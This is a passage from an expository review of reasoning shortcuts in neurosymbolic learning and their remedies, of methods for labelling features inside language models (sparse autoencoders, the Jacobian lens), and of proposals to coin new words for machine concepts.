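A later study gives some idea of why the labelled examples help. In *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts*, Galván-López, Upreti and colleagues (2026) start with a stored list of solutions that the rules allow. For a sum of 10, these are the nine pairs from (1, 9) to (9, 1). Their method gives more weight to pairs whose digits resemble the prototypes, then trains the network towards the weighted pairs. An earlier method also searched the allowed solutions but was guided only by the network's own predictions, which contain no information about what digits look like at the start of training. On MNIST-EvenOdd, that earlier method read 27% of the digits correctly, while the method with prototypes read 96%. In Visual Sudoku, the system sees a 4 × 4 grid of handwritten digits and learns only whether the grid is valid. There the figures were 32% without prototypes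 and 99% with them.

These gains are large, but handwritten digits and simple shapes are easier cases because images of the same concept look alike. A pedestrian can be near or far, partly hidden or at the edge of the frame. Andolfi and Giunchiglia report that prototypes also improved concepts on BDD-OIA. But in their comparison of remedies, Marconato and colleagues list both prototypes and ordinary concept labels as failing to prevent all shortcuts on that task, although both succeeded on the arithmetic and coloured-shape tasks.

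Other systems rarely take the shortcuts available to them. In *Reasoning Shortcuts and Value Symmetries*, Xu (2026) trained systems ten times on each of several digit arithmetic tasks. In 40,000 evaluations, the systems misread the digits but still gave the correct answer 94 times. In every case the answer was a product equal to zero. If one digit is 0, the product is zero however the system reads the other digit. When Xu changed the rule so that 7 had this property instead, all the shortcuts occurred with 7. Twelve other answers could also be reached by misreading the digits, but no system reached them that way.

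Many of the 94 cases may have been ordinary mistakes that happened to satisfy the rule. Xu estimated that random misreadings at the systems' error rates would produce 6.2 such cases per training run, compared with 9.4 in the experiment. Even so, the results show that the number of possible shortcuts doesn't predict how often a system will take them. An engineer can use that number to check whether correct answers guarantee correct concepts, but has to inspect the trained system to find out what it learned.

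### How hard is it to check a task in advance?

*Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (Takemura, Inoue and Nishino, 2026) treats the question as a puzzle in which rules restrict how a system can label its outputs. In a small example, a system has one output for each of the digits 0, 1, 2 and 3. The labels for the first and last outputs must add up to 3, and so must the labels for the middle two. Eight one-to-one assignments satisfy both rules, but only one is correct.

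If an engineer labels the output for 1, two assignments remain. (Takemura and colleagues count four, which is right only if the system may use the same digit twice.) If the engineer also labels the output for 0, only the intended assignment remains.

In larger tasks, there may be no quick way to tell whether any shortcuts exist. A single wrong assignment that obeys all the rules proves that a task has a shortcut, and a computer can check such an assignment easily, but proving that a task has none requires ruling out every alternative. Takemura and colleagues prove that deciding whether a task is free of shortcuts is coNP-complete, which means it is as hard as proving that a logical formula has no solution. Counting the shortcuts is #P-complete, or as hard as counting the solutions of a formula, and finding the smallest set of extra rules that removes them is NP-hard. No known algorithm solves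 any of these problems quickly in every case.

These results concern the worst case, and many real tasks may be easier. Takemura and colleagues wrote a program that checks whether a set of rules permits only the intended assignment, and tested it on eight kinds of benchmark task. A tool in rsbench estimates the number of shortcuts. To keep the calculation manageable, it assumes that the extractor processes each object separately, so it can miss shortcuts in a network that processes the whole image at once.

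Much of Takemura and colleagues' theory also assumes one-to-one assignments, an assumption that can hide shortcuts. The MNIST-Half benchmark uses the digits 0 to 4 and four sums: 0 + 0 = 0, 0 + 1 = 1, 2 + 3 = 5 and 2 + 4 = 6. These sums fix the readings of 0 and 1 but allow three sets of readings for the other digits. Only the correct set gives every digit a different reading, so a theory that assumes one-to-one assignments would miss the other two.

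| Reading of 2 | Reading of 3 | Reading of 4 | One-to-one with 0 and 1 included? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 4 | Yes |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | No, because it uses 3 twice |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | No, because it uses 1 twice |

A check limited to one-to-one readings would find no shortcuts in this task, although a network could learn either of the wrong readings. Takemura and colleagues' program can also search for readings that use a digit twice, which a cautious engineer would need to do.

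Xu also criticises the part of the theory that explains shortcuts through symmetries, which are ways of relabelling values that leave the rules satisfied. The original definition requires all concepts to share one set of values, so it doesn't suit a benchmark in which objects have two possible colours and three possible shapes. When Xu added dummy values to make such a task fit the definition, symmetry appeared to leave 91% of pairs of solutions unexplained. When each concept had its own set of values, the figure was 0%.

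### Comparing the remedies

The table compares what the main remedies require and guarantee, according to Marconato and colleagues. The last column shows the effect of each remedy on the two-concept driving example, which has 26 wrong mappings to remove.

| Remedy | Main cost | Guarantee | Wrong mappings left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept labels | People must label concepts in many images | Removes all shortcuts if the labels cover every combination | 0 with full coverage, 2 without labels for scenes that contain both |
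| Extra task | Correct answers for another task | Can only reduce the number | 3 with the emergency rule |
| Edited knowledge | An expert must find and write a suitable rule | None in general | Depends on the rule |
| Prototypes | A few labelled examples per concept | As good as full concept labels if each concept's images form a separate cluster | 0 if they do |
| Reconstruction | Another network to rebuild the image | Removes mappings that merge different scenes | 5 if rebuilding works perfectly |
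| Reported uncertainty | Several extractors or a more complex one | Removes none, but can warn users | 26 |

Concept labels address the problem directly, but a flexible network can learn the labelled combinations of concepts correctly and still get the others wrong. Twenty yes-or-no concepts have more than a million combinations. Engineers need fewer labels if they make the network process each object separately, because what it learns about a pedestrian in one scene then carries over to other scenes.

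An extra task works well when it separates concepts that the first task treats alike. If the car trains on emergencies as well as ordinary driving, it must distinguish a red light from a pedestrian. Three wrong mappings remain, but they are wrong only about whether there is also a red light when there is a pedestrian, which affects neither task.

The choice of tasks determines which wrong readings of the digits still give correct answers. Adding "is the first digit larger?" to the sums 4 + 5 and 3 + 2 rules out some of them, but the system could still read 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 4 and 2 as 1. Adding the product instead also leaves a shortcut, because swapping 4 with 5 changes neither the sum nor the product, although Marconato and colleagues recommend this approach and say that it removes every shortcut. Using the sum, the product and the comparison together leaves only the intended reading.

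Editing the system's knowledge requires no new labels. Marconato and colleagues suggest adding a rule that a red light and a green light can't appear together. If a pedestrian crosses while the light is green, the rule prevents the system from reporting the pedestrian as a red light. But this works only if something else makes the system recognise green lights correctly, since otherwise it could report "red" and leave out "green". The rule also doesn't determine what the system reports when no green light is visible. And the knowledge for some tasks can't be edited this way, because adding a rule to arithmetic, for example, would change what addition means.

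Reconstruction, which trains the system to redraw its input from its concepts, needs no concept labels either. It excludes a mapping that uses "red light" for both pedestrians and red lights, because the system couldn't tell which one to draw. It can't exclude a mapping that simply swaps the two names, and redrawing a whole street scene is much harder than redrawing a digit.

Takemura and Inoue propose connecting the rules to the network differently, so that each network output corresponds to exactly one statement in the logic. They report fewer shortcuts than with earlier methods on variants of digit tasks. But in their worked example for MNIST-Half, the rules state that a sum of 5 comes from a 2 and a 3. That alone rules out the wrong readings of those digits, so the more specific rules may account for part of the improvement.

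Engineers could also let the system learn its own concepts and rename them afterwards. If it has swapped "pedestrian" and "red light", they need only a few labelled images to find the error and exchange the names. Renaming fails if the system uses one value for both, because a new name can't separate them.

### Systems that report their uncertainty

When engineers can't remove a shortcut, they can try to make the system uncertain about the affected concepts. *A homotopy-type-theoretic generalization of neurosymbolic inference* (2026) describes the ideal as equal probabilities for all the combinations of concepts that can't be distinguished using the training data. For a scene with a pedestrian, the car's extractor would give "red light only", "pedestrian only" and "both" a probability of one third each. The car would still be certain to stop, but the probabilities would show that the system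 was uncertain about the reason.

Many existing extractors can't represent this kind of uncertainty, because they treat concepts as independent. In the example, "red light" and "pedestrian" each have a probability of two thirds. If they were independent, the probability of neither would be 1/3 × 1/3, or about 11%, and the car would no longer be certain to stop. An extractor that treats them as independent can make stopping certain only by giving at least one of them a probability of 1, so training pushes it towards false confidence.

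The bears method avoids this by training several extractors, usually 5 to 10, and encouraging them to learn different concepts. One might label every reason to stop as a pedestrian, and another as a red light. Their average is uncertain about these two concepts but confident about any concept on which all the extractors agree. NeSyDM, a newer method, trains one extractor that fills in the concepts step by step, so later concepts can depend on earlier ones. Marconato and colleagues report that NeSyDM's confidence reflects its accuracy at least as well as that of bears.

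Engineers can also use a system's uncertainty to reduce the number of concept labels they need, by asking people to label the concepts about which the system is least certain. This worked in experiments with the bears method. Without such a method, a system's confidence is a poor guide to where labels are needed, because it tends to assign high confidence to wrong concepts.

Agreement between extractors doesn't prove that they are right, though. Several networks with the same design may all learn the same shortcut, perhaps because it is easier to learn. bears therefore trains its extractors to differ, but 5 or 10 of them may still miss some wrong mappings.

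### When a foundation model supplies the concepts

Engineers increasingly get concepts or concept labels from foundation models, which are large networks trained on broad collections of text and images. This avoids part of the problem, because a model that isn't trained further on stop-and-go decisions isn't rewarded for confusing pedestrians with red lights. Marconato and colleagues also expect broad training to act somewhat like concept labels and extra tasks, because a model must separate basic colours and shapes to match millions of images with their captions.

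*The Road to Generalizable Neuro-Symbolic Learning Should be Paved with Foundation Models* (2025) compares the two approaches. In one, researchers used correct final answers to train a network through Scallop, a neuro-symbolic system. In the other, they prompted Google's Gemini model to identify the symbols and passed these to a program. On problems that only the trained system solved, people mostly disagreed with the symbols it had used. The paper calls this "symbol hallucination", because the network outputs symbols that aren't in the input but lead the program to the correct answer.

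This suggests that the trained system's advantage came largely from wrong symbols. But the comparison covers only problems that Scallop got right and Gemini got wrong, so it doesn't measure how often either makes such errors overall. The paper's term is broader than "reasoning shortcut", since it includes cases where the program is faulty and only wrong symbols can produce the right answer.

Foundation models also make mistakes. Marconato and colleagues cite studies in which these models failed to identify some basic visual concepts. If engineers use the models' outputs as concept labels, the car's extractor will learn those mistakes. Nobody has established whether foundation models also take reasoning shortcuts in the strict sense, and the existing theory covers only systems with a separate extractor and inference layer.

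The problem grows if a system learns the rules as well as the concepts. Its extractor might output "yes" for "red light" when there is none, while its learned rule makes the car go when the value is "yes", so the two errors cancel out. Marconato and colleagues call these combined errors joint reasoning shortcuts and say they can vastly outnumber ordinary ones. Concept labels can make the concepts accurate, but the system may still learn a wrong rule that fits the training data.

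## Can features inside large models be labelled in human words?

A foundation model that recognises pedestrians has learned concepts that nobody chose for it. Concept classifiers can test its activity for concepts an analyst already has in mind. To find others, researchers split the activity into thousands of features, treat each one as a candidate concept, and look for a word or phrase that fits it. Unlike a concept bottleneck, this approach finds the features before naming them.

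### Why single neurons mix concepts

Neurons, the network's individual units, are the simplest candidates for labelling, but no single word fits a typical neuron in a language model because it becomes active in several unrelated contexts. The usual explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which Elhage and colleagues studied in small networks. According to this hypothesis, a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction in the space of neuron activations and letting the directions overlap.

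Two neurons can represent three concepts this way. Suppose dogs has the direction (1, 0), taxes (−0.5, 0.87) and rain (−0.5, −0.87), which are 120 degrees apart. To read off a concept, we multiply each neuron's activity by the matching number in the concept's direction, add the products and treat a negative total as zero. A text about dogs produces the activity (1, 0), which gives 1 for dogs and 0 for the other two. A text about dogs and taxes produces (0.5, 0.87), which gives 0 for rain and 0.5 each for dogs and taxes, half of what each would give alone.

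The overlap therefore does little harm as long as few concepts occur together, and most sentences involve only a tiny share of what a model knows about. But the overlap makes the neurons hard to name, because the first neuron's activation rises for dogs and falls for both taxes and rain.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue in *Steering LLMs?* that neurons have to be mixed if a model has many more concepts than neurons. They also note that some researchers dispute the underlying assumption that concepts correspond to directions.

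### Splitting activity into a few features

A sparse autoencoder tries to recover such directions from recorded activity, without any labels. It is a small separate network with two parts. The encoder turns the activity *x* into a long list of feature values *z*, most of which are zero. The decoder multiplies each value by that feature's direction and adds up the results to get *x̂*, an approximation of the original activity:

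*z* = *σ*(*xW*ₑ + *b*ₑ), *x̂* = *zW*ₔ + *b*ₔ.

Here *W*ₑ and *W*ₔ are the weights of the encoder and decoder, *b*ₑ and *b*ₔ are constants, and *σ* sets values below a threshold to zero. Each row of *W*ₔ is the direction of one feature, and researchers call the whole collection a dictionary. Training minimises

‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + *λ*‖*z*‖₀.

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is the number of nonzero features multiplied by *λ*, which engineers choose. Suppose one description of the activity uses 20 features and leaves a squared error of 3, while another uses 30 and leaves 2.5. If *λ* is 0.1, the totals are 5 and 5.5, so training leads to the description with 20 features. If *λ* is 0.01, the totals are 3.2 and 2.8, so it leads to the one with 30. The features that researchers find therefore depend partly on *λ*, which is not a property of the model they are studying.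 Other versions penalise the sum of the feature values instead of the count, or keep only a fixed number of the largest values.

This formula doesn't refer to human concepts, but researchers hope that when a description has few parts, people will recognise them. Jørgensen and Hansen cite some support for this, a comparison in which features from sparse autoencoders were more specific to one meaning than single neurons were.

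### How another model writes the labels

A dictionary can have more than 100,000 features, too many for people to label by hand. Researchers usually collect the texts on which a feature is most active and ask a language model to describe what they have in common. To score the description, they give it to a language model along with new texts and ask the model to predict which texts will activate the feature.

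In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) scored each label on 100 texts that activated its feature and 100 that didn't, so random guessing would score about 0.5. For dictionaries of about 32,000 features, the average score was 0.72, and the middle half of the labels scored between 0.62 and 0.8. One of the best labels, which scored 0.95, described percent signs after numbers that represent proportions or rates.

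A balanced test, which uses equal numbers of texts that do and don't activate a feature, can make a label look more precise than it is. Suppose a label fits 90% of the texts that activate a feature and 10% of those that don't, which gives a score of 0.9. If one text in a thousand activates the feature, a million texts include 1,000 that do, and the label fits 900 of them. It also fits 99,900 of the others, so fewer than 1% of the texts it fits activate the feature.

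A neuron's apparent meaning can also depend on which collection of texts researchers use to identify it, as it did in earlier work that Jørgensen and Hansen describe.

### Does a feature fire on the cases its label names?

A good label needs both precision and recall. Precision is the share of a feature's active cases that the label fits, and recall is the share of the label's cases that activate the feature. A feature labelled "baseball" that is active for every sport has low precision, so its label should be broader. If the feature is active only for baseball injuries, the label has low recall and should be narrower.

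The sparsity penalty can itself reduce recall. Suppose a dictionary has one feature for words that start with L and another for the word "lion". Both should be active for "lion", but training can lower the penalty by building the L direction into the lion feature and switching the L feature off for that word. The reconstruction is just as good with one active feature instead of two. *A is for Absorption* (2024) proves that when a specific feature occurs only alongside a general one, the penalty falls as the specific feature absorbs more of the general one, while the reconstruction stays perfect.

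The general feature still looks like "starts with L" on nearly every example, so a person who reads only its strongest examples is unlikely to notice the exceptions. Such exceptions could matter. If an engineer used a feature labelled "pedestrian" to trigger an alarm, and another feature had absorbed the cases of children on scooters, the alarm would not go off for those children.

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tested how well labelled features detect the concepts their labels name. They took 500 automatic labels for each of two layers in two of Google's Gemma 2 models, and had another language model write passages with and without each concept. Some passages without the concept were made difficult on purpose by using a related word in a different sense. For the concept of rivers, such a passage might mention a bank that lends money.

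The labelled features ranked a passage with the concept above one without it only about 70% of the time, compared with 94% for a linear classifier trained on 144 examples. When Wu and colleagues ignored the labels and used the same examples to pick the best feature for each concept from the dictionary, the result rose to 92%. This suggests that the dictionary often contained a suitable feature but the label was attached to a different one.

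However, a classifier that only counted words scored 91% on the same passages. The chosen features may therefore have detected telltale words rather than the concepts. Wu and colleagues blame part of the poor result on the automatic labels, which tend to describe particular words and miss more abstract ideas.

### Does changing a feature have the labelled effect?

To test whether a feature also affects the model's output, researchers increase the feature's value while the model generates text, a method called steering. If a feature represents baseball, increasing it should make the model mention baseball.

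*AxBench* scores each answer from 0 to 2 on each of three criteria: including the concept, following the user's instruction, and fluency. It combines the three scores with a harmonic mean, so an answer that mentions the concept (say, baseball) in every sentence but ignores the instruction gets 0 overall. The table compares detection and steering scores, averaged over both models.

| Method | Detection (0.5 is guessing) | Steering (out of 2) |
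|---|---|---|
| Asking a language model in words | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Difference in average activity with and without the concept | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear classifier | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Feature chosen by its automatic label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |

A direction that detects a concept well may be of little use for making the model produce it. The linear classifier was among the best detectors, but steering the model with its direction had little effect. Choosing features with labelled examples greatly improved detection and slightly worsened steering. Asking the model to mention the concept worked best by far, although Jørgensen and Hansen consider this comparison a little unfair because developers train these models to follow instructions.

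Jørgensen and Hansen argue that *AxBench* underestimated the features because of how it chose and labelled them. They took their labels from tags that users had attached to posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. They measured how often each feature was active in each post and looked for the tag that matched best. They dropped rare tags and features that showed little sign of affecting the output, then kept the 50 best matches. Steering with these features worked almost as well as LoRA, a light form of further training, but not as well as prompting.

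This shows that some features have accurate labels and the expected effects, but not how common such features are, since the selection favoured ones that were likely to work.

### Does a second training run find the same features?

If a dictionary lists the concepts a model uses, a second dictionary of the same model should list them too. Paulo and Belrose trained pairs of sparse autoencoders on the same activity, in the same order, but with different random starting weights. They paired each feature in one dictionary with a feature in the other so that the directions matched as closely as possible, once for encoder directions and once for decoder directions. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity (1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones) of at least 0.7 each time.

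For a small language model, Pythia 160M, the two dictionaries shared 42% of their features. For one layer of the much larger Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 features per dictionary, they shared only 30%. Among nine dictionaries of the small model, about 35% of the features in any one appeared in none of the others.

Some unshared features were meaningful. One had a label about abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court case citations, with a score of 0.865, but its closest match in the other dictionary responded to something unrelated. A researcher who had trained only the other dictionary would have had no evidence that the model distinguished these abbreviations.

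The result depends on the type of autoencoder. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) reported that its training runs were robust to the random seed. Paulo and Belrose say that earlier studies that found more than 90% agreement used smaller dictionaries and a different design. In their own tests, overlap was higher with that design and with longer training, and lower with larger dictionaries.

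Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, offer a partial explanation. The features that recur across runs carry most of the information needed to reconstruct the activity and predict the model's output. The others each have little effect, and most respond to rare patterns in the surface form of the text. Groups of these unstable features still cover the same small region of activity in every run, so they are not random, but each run divides that region differently.

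Two maps can show the same town even if one measures positions north and east while the other measures north-east and north-west. If a dictionary's axes are equally arbitrary, a name may suit the group of features better than any single feature. A feature can also split into several more specific ones. Paulo and Belrose describe work in which this happens when a small dictionary is replaced by a larger one, and in which another autoencoder breaks features down further.

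### Words the model is ready to produce

Automatic labels come from the inputs that activate a feature. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, start from the output instead. They work at the AI company Anthropic and mostly studied its model Claude Sonnet 4.5. Their method, the Jacobian lens, finds the direction of activity that makes the model more likely to produce a given word, either immediately or later in the text:

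1. Record the activity at one layer while the model reads a prompt.
2. Calculate how a small change in that activity would change the final layer, at the same position and at every later one.
3. Average this effect over many positions and 1,000 prompts.
4. Apply the model's own output weights, which turn activity in the final layer into a score for each token.

If *h*ₗ is the activity at layer *l* and position *t*, and *h*′ is the final activity at the same or a later position, the third step gives

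*J*ₗ = E[∂*h*′ / ∂*h*ₗ].

Multiplying *h*ₗ by *J*ₗ and then by the output weights gives, after some rescaling, a ranked list of tokens. Averaging over contexts helps separate a general tendency to produce a word from a coincidence. A direction that raises the score for "spider" by 2 in every context has an average effect of 2, while one that raises it by 6 in one context out of a hundred and has no effect in the others has an average effect of only 0.06.

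With this method, no second model has to guess at a label. Each direction's label is the token it promotes.

The lens often shows concepts that appear in neither the prompt nor the answer. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the list in the middle layers includes "spider". When Gurnee and colleagues swapped the values along the "spider" and "ant" directions and left the rest of the activity unchanged, the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions with an unstated middle step, such swaps produced the expected new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

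The lens directions account for only part of how the model represents a concept. Gurnee and colleagues calculated a direction for each unstated step without using the lens, then split it into a combination of up to 25 lens directions, which typically accounted for 10 to 15% of the variation, and a remainder. Swapping the lens part changed the answer as expected in 61% of trials. Swapping the remainder did so in 28%, and in only 6% when the researchers held the lens values fixed. The remainder therefore affects the answer mostly through the part that the model can put into words.

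### What the words leave out

The model also uses much information without these word directions. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model passages in one language and swapped that language's direction with another language's. The table shows the results of swapping "Spanish" for "French" in questions about a Spanish passage.

| Task | Normal answer | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the passage's language | Spanish | French |
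| Name a famous author in that language | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Name the currency before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Detect a French sentence added to the passage | Yes | Yes |

The model evidently has another representation of Spanish that guides its writing. After the swap, an auditor who read only the lens could conclude that the model treated the passage as French, although it was still writing in Spanish.

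Gurnee and colleagues use the term "J-space" for the part of the model's activity made up of a few lens directions. They compare it to the workspace in global workspace theory, which holds that the brain makes a small selection of information available to many processes at once. They take no position on whether the model has experiences. Switching off the strongest lens directions barely affected the model's performance on multiple-choice tests or grammar judgments, but sharply reduced its performance on questions that required it to work through several steps without writing them out.

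The J-space accounted for at most 10% of the variation in the model's activity, and most sparse autoencoder features lay outside it. After the researchers excluded features that simply trigger the next word, at most about 15% of the features in any layer passed their test for belonging to the J-space. The features outside it mostly dealt with syntax and bookkeeping. One tracked the first digit of a page range in an academic citation. People can describe such a feature accurately, but the model seems to use it without having a word available for it.

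The lens covers only concepts that have a single token, so "blackmail" may appear as "black". Its lists are mostly unreadable in roughly the first third of the layers, and some lists in later layers don't make sense either. It also doesn't solve the binding problem, because a list containing "dog", "man" and "bites" doesn't show who bit whom.

Most of the results come from Anthropic's tests of its own models. *J-Space*, an explainer on Hugging Face, reproduces a small example on an open model, but evidence from outside the company is still limited.

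### Models that describe activity in sentences

Other methods train a model to describe activity in ordinary language. Gurnee and colleagues mention systems that answer questions about an activity vector, and natural-language autoencoders, which turn the vector into text and then try to rebuild the vector from that text. The resulting descriptions can express ideas that a list of single words can't, but they may also contain fabricated details.

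As with joint reasoning shortcuts, two errors can cancel out. Suppose one network describes the vector for a dangerous dose of medicine as "a sunny afternoon", and the other learns to turn that phrase back into the same vector. The reconstruction would be excellent even though the description is false.

Gurnee and colleagues tried to reduce this risk with a method called the oracle lens, which they tested on Haiku 4.5. They first trained one network to turn phrases into directions of activity, based on the model's activity just before it would produce a given word. They then froze this network and trained another to propose phrases whose directions add up to the activity they wanted to describe. Because the first network is frozen, training can't produce a private code shared by the two networks.

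For a conversation about a painkiller overdose, the oracle lens produced "this dosage be toxic and that's dangerous!" before the model had replied. On average, its phrases accounted for 31% of the variation in the activity, on a rescaled measure. This figure doesn't show how many of the phrases are true. Judging by the method's design, Gurnee and colleagues suspect that it invents less than natural-language autoencoders do.

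The researchers also measured more directly how accurately a model describes its own activity. They added the direction for a word to the activity on the user's message, told the model that someone might have implanted a thought, and asked what it detected. It reported the right word in about 54% of trials. When they switched off the 1% of attention heads that did most to pass lens directions between positions, the rate fell to 9%. The reports therefore depended on the model's internal state, but they were wrong or missing almost half the time even in the normal model.

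### Names or rough glosses?

Some directions behave as their labels suggest. If a direction labelled "France" represents the country, replacing it with the one labelled "China" should change every answer that depends on the country. Gurnee and colleagues found that this swap changed the model's answers about the capital, the language and the continent. Across all their tests with countries, swaps produced the expected answer 42 times out of 48.

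Different methods also sometimes give the same feature similar labels. An automatic labeller described one feature as "numeric constraints and ranges", based on the texts that activated it. The Jacobian lens linked the same feature to forms of the word "limit" in several languages, based on its effect on the output. Neither method had access to the other's result, so the agreement is good evidence that the feature represents something close to limits.

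Other labels are only rough descriptions. The swaps that worked well for countries failed in all 48 tests with number words at normal strength. After the model had read only the word "shark" in a list, the lens also showed "whale", "submarine" and "ocean", almost none of which had appeared. An auditor who took each word as the name of something the model was representing would wrongly report a submarine. The words make more sense as a group that points to a general topic.

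Disagreement between dictionaries doesn't settle whether features can be labelled in human words. Human languages divide up colours and family relationships differently, and a word can be a real name in one language without an exact equivalent in another. Paulo and Belrose similarly see a set of features as one useful way, among several, of dividing up a model's activity. But some researchers had hoped to list every feature in a model and use the list to check, for example, that the model would never lie. No dictionary can support such a check if another training run would reveal features it lacks.

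Explaining a single answer requires much less of a label. The label has to fit the feature on similar inputs, and changing the feature has to change the answer as the label predicts. By this standard, "spider" is a good label for a direction in Sonnet 4.5 when the question is about webs and legs, even if another method would divide the same activity into different features.

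## What if people have no word for what a machine has learned?

Researchers label features with words that people already use. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue that these words will often fail because humans and machines have different concepts. They propose coining new words (neologisms) for machine concepts that people lack and for human concepts that people want to teach to machines.

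### How far do human and machine concepts overlap?

Hewitt and colleagues assume, without trying to prove it, that machines and people have different concepts, and they illustrate this with the board game Go. In 2016, the program AlphaGo won its second game against the champion Lee Sedol after playing a 37th move that top human players would not usually have considered. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that AlphaGo had recognised a general pattern on the board for which people still have no concept. But a program could also find a surprising move without any new concept, by calculating further ahead than people can.

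Hewitt and colleagues expect machine concepts to differ from human ones even where the two seem to match. OpenAI researchers found a single unit in a network whose activity correlated reasonably well with whether a text was positive or negative, and they called it the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt and colleagues think it probably departs from the human idea of sentiment in systematic ways that nobody has worked out.

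Chess provides evidence that what a machine learns can overlap with human concepts. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess only by playing against itself, without any human games or any reward for human-like play, so it can't have picked up human concepts by imitating people. Yet *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that researchers could predict the values of many human chess concepts from the activity in its network.

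Everyday categories are harder to compare, because people treat membership as a matter of degree. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (2025) combines ratings from three classic psychology studies into a test for language models that covers 1,049 items in 34 categories. In these ratings, an orange is a typical fruit and a squash is a less typical one. A model could use the word "fruit" correctly in most sentences and still not rank fruits from more to less typical as people do.

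*How Humans and LLMs Organize Conceptual Knowledge* (2025) tested the ordering with 187 categories in Italian. For each category, the researchers took the examples that people name most and least readily, then checked whether language models gave the first a higher probability of being a member. The models did worse on categories for which people name many examples. The researchers attribute this to the first example standing out more when people name only a few. Some of the models' errors may therefore come from categories in which people have no strong favourite either.

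### Do networks converge on the same concepts?

The differences might also disappear on their own. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung et al., 2024) proposes that networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. Photographs and sentences are both records of the same world, so networks that model either one well enough should end up with similar representations.

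Researchers compared a vision model with a language model using images with captions. Suppose one image shows a peach. The vision model's vectors determine the ten other images most similar to it, and the language model's vectors determine the ten other captions most similar to its caption. If four of those captions belong to four of those images, the score for the peach is 0.4. The average score over all the pairs measures how alike the two models are without matching their individual units.

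Among 78 vision models, those that performed well on a range of tasks resembled each other more than the weaker ones did. Language models that were better at predicting text also matched vision models more closely. Huh and colleagues suggest that each new task rules out some representations, so fewer would work for a model that can do many tasks. They also acknowledge that networks with different senses may never converge completely, since touch can convey an object's shape but not its colour.

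Part of the apparent convergence comes from how researchers measured it. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identifies two biases that favour large models. Larger models use longer vectors, and with only about a thousand images, long vectors can seem related by chance. Larger models also have more layers, and researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. If one model has 20 layers and the other has 30, they report the best of 600 comparisons.

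To correct for both biases, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched the images, then repeated the whole comparison many times. This shows how high the score can go by chance. If *s* is the real score, *τ* is a threshold that only about 5% of the shuffled scores exceed, and 1 is the highest possible score, the corrected score is

max(0, (*s* − *τ*) / (1 − *τ*)).

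A score of 0.4 becomes 0.2 if the threshold is 0.25, and 0 if the threshold is 0.5.

They applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models. One common measure uses the similarities between all the items at once. After the correction, its correlation with the language models' ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, and its scores no longer rose systematically with model size. For the nearest-neighbour measure, the correlation stayed at about 0.85. Better models are therefore more alike in which items they place close together, but not in how far apart they place them. Gröger and colleagues regard this as refining the original hypothesis rather than refuting it.

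Two networks can place the same things near each other and still lack a shared vocabulary, because a name also needs a boundary. Both could place peaches next to nectarines, for example, while only one separates them into two categories. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) makes a related criticism, based on what philosophers call the disjunction problem. Suppose some activity rises for peaches and also for nectarines in poor light. It could represent peaches and sometimes be wrong, or it could correctly represent "peach or badly lit nectarine". Correlations between two networks can't show which is right, so the paper recommends looking at how a network uses the activity in its tasks.

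Other critics accept that the representations are similar but question what they are converging on. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) observes that researchers don't agree on the answer. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) objects that representations can't converge on the probabilities of events in the world, because those probabilities are not a representation.

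Most of this evidence also compares machines with other machines. Huh and colleagues do cite studies in which networks resemble brain activity and match people's judgments of which images look alike, but those results don't show that networks and people sort the images into the same categories.

In reply to the argument from scale, Hewitt and colleagues say that the gap between human and machine concepts will probably widen. They point out that people can't explain why a meaningless change to one word of a prompt sometimes transforms a model's answer, and that future machines will do things no person can do. The second point is weaker than it looks, because superhuman performance doesn't require unfamiliar concepts. For example, a pocket calculator multiplies better than anyone, and people understand what it does.

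### The case for new words

Words tend to stay in use when they are neither too specific nor too general. Nobody has coined a word for the exact position of the chairs around one table, because nobody would use it again. "Thing" applies to so much that it conveys little. "Doomscrolling" falls between these extremes. Hewitt and colleagues think explanations of AI should have a similar middle level of detail. A complete record of a network's calculations is too detailed to be useful, and a list of its inputs and outputs is not enough to predict what it will do next.

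A new word can also combine with the rest of the language. English speakers who know "house" can form "houseboat" and "courthouse", or ask for a smaller house. Researchers can add a feature's direction to a network's activity. If the feature had a name, a user could also combine it with other words, and ask for an answer with more of that quality, or with that quality but without flattery.

The third argument is that researchers are biased toward finding human ideas in machines, and a familiar label makes them more likely to stop checking. Hewitt and colleagues would label the sentiment neuron's concept "sentiment" with a small M, for "machine", as a reminder that its meaning is still unknown. Unfamiliar labels help protect against this bias, but readers learn nothing from them until somebody explains them. Adding a letter to the old word makes the label easier to remember, but it also keeps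 some of the old associations.

A new word works only if its users can learn the concept it names. Hewitt and colleagues borrow an idea from the psychologist Lev Vygotsky, who described a zone between what learners can do alone and what they can do with help. A new word should refer to something in that zone.

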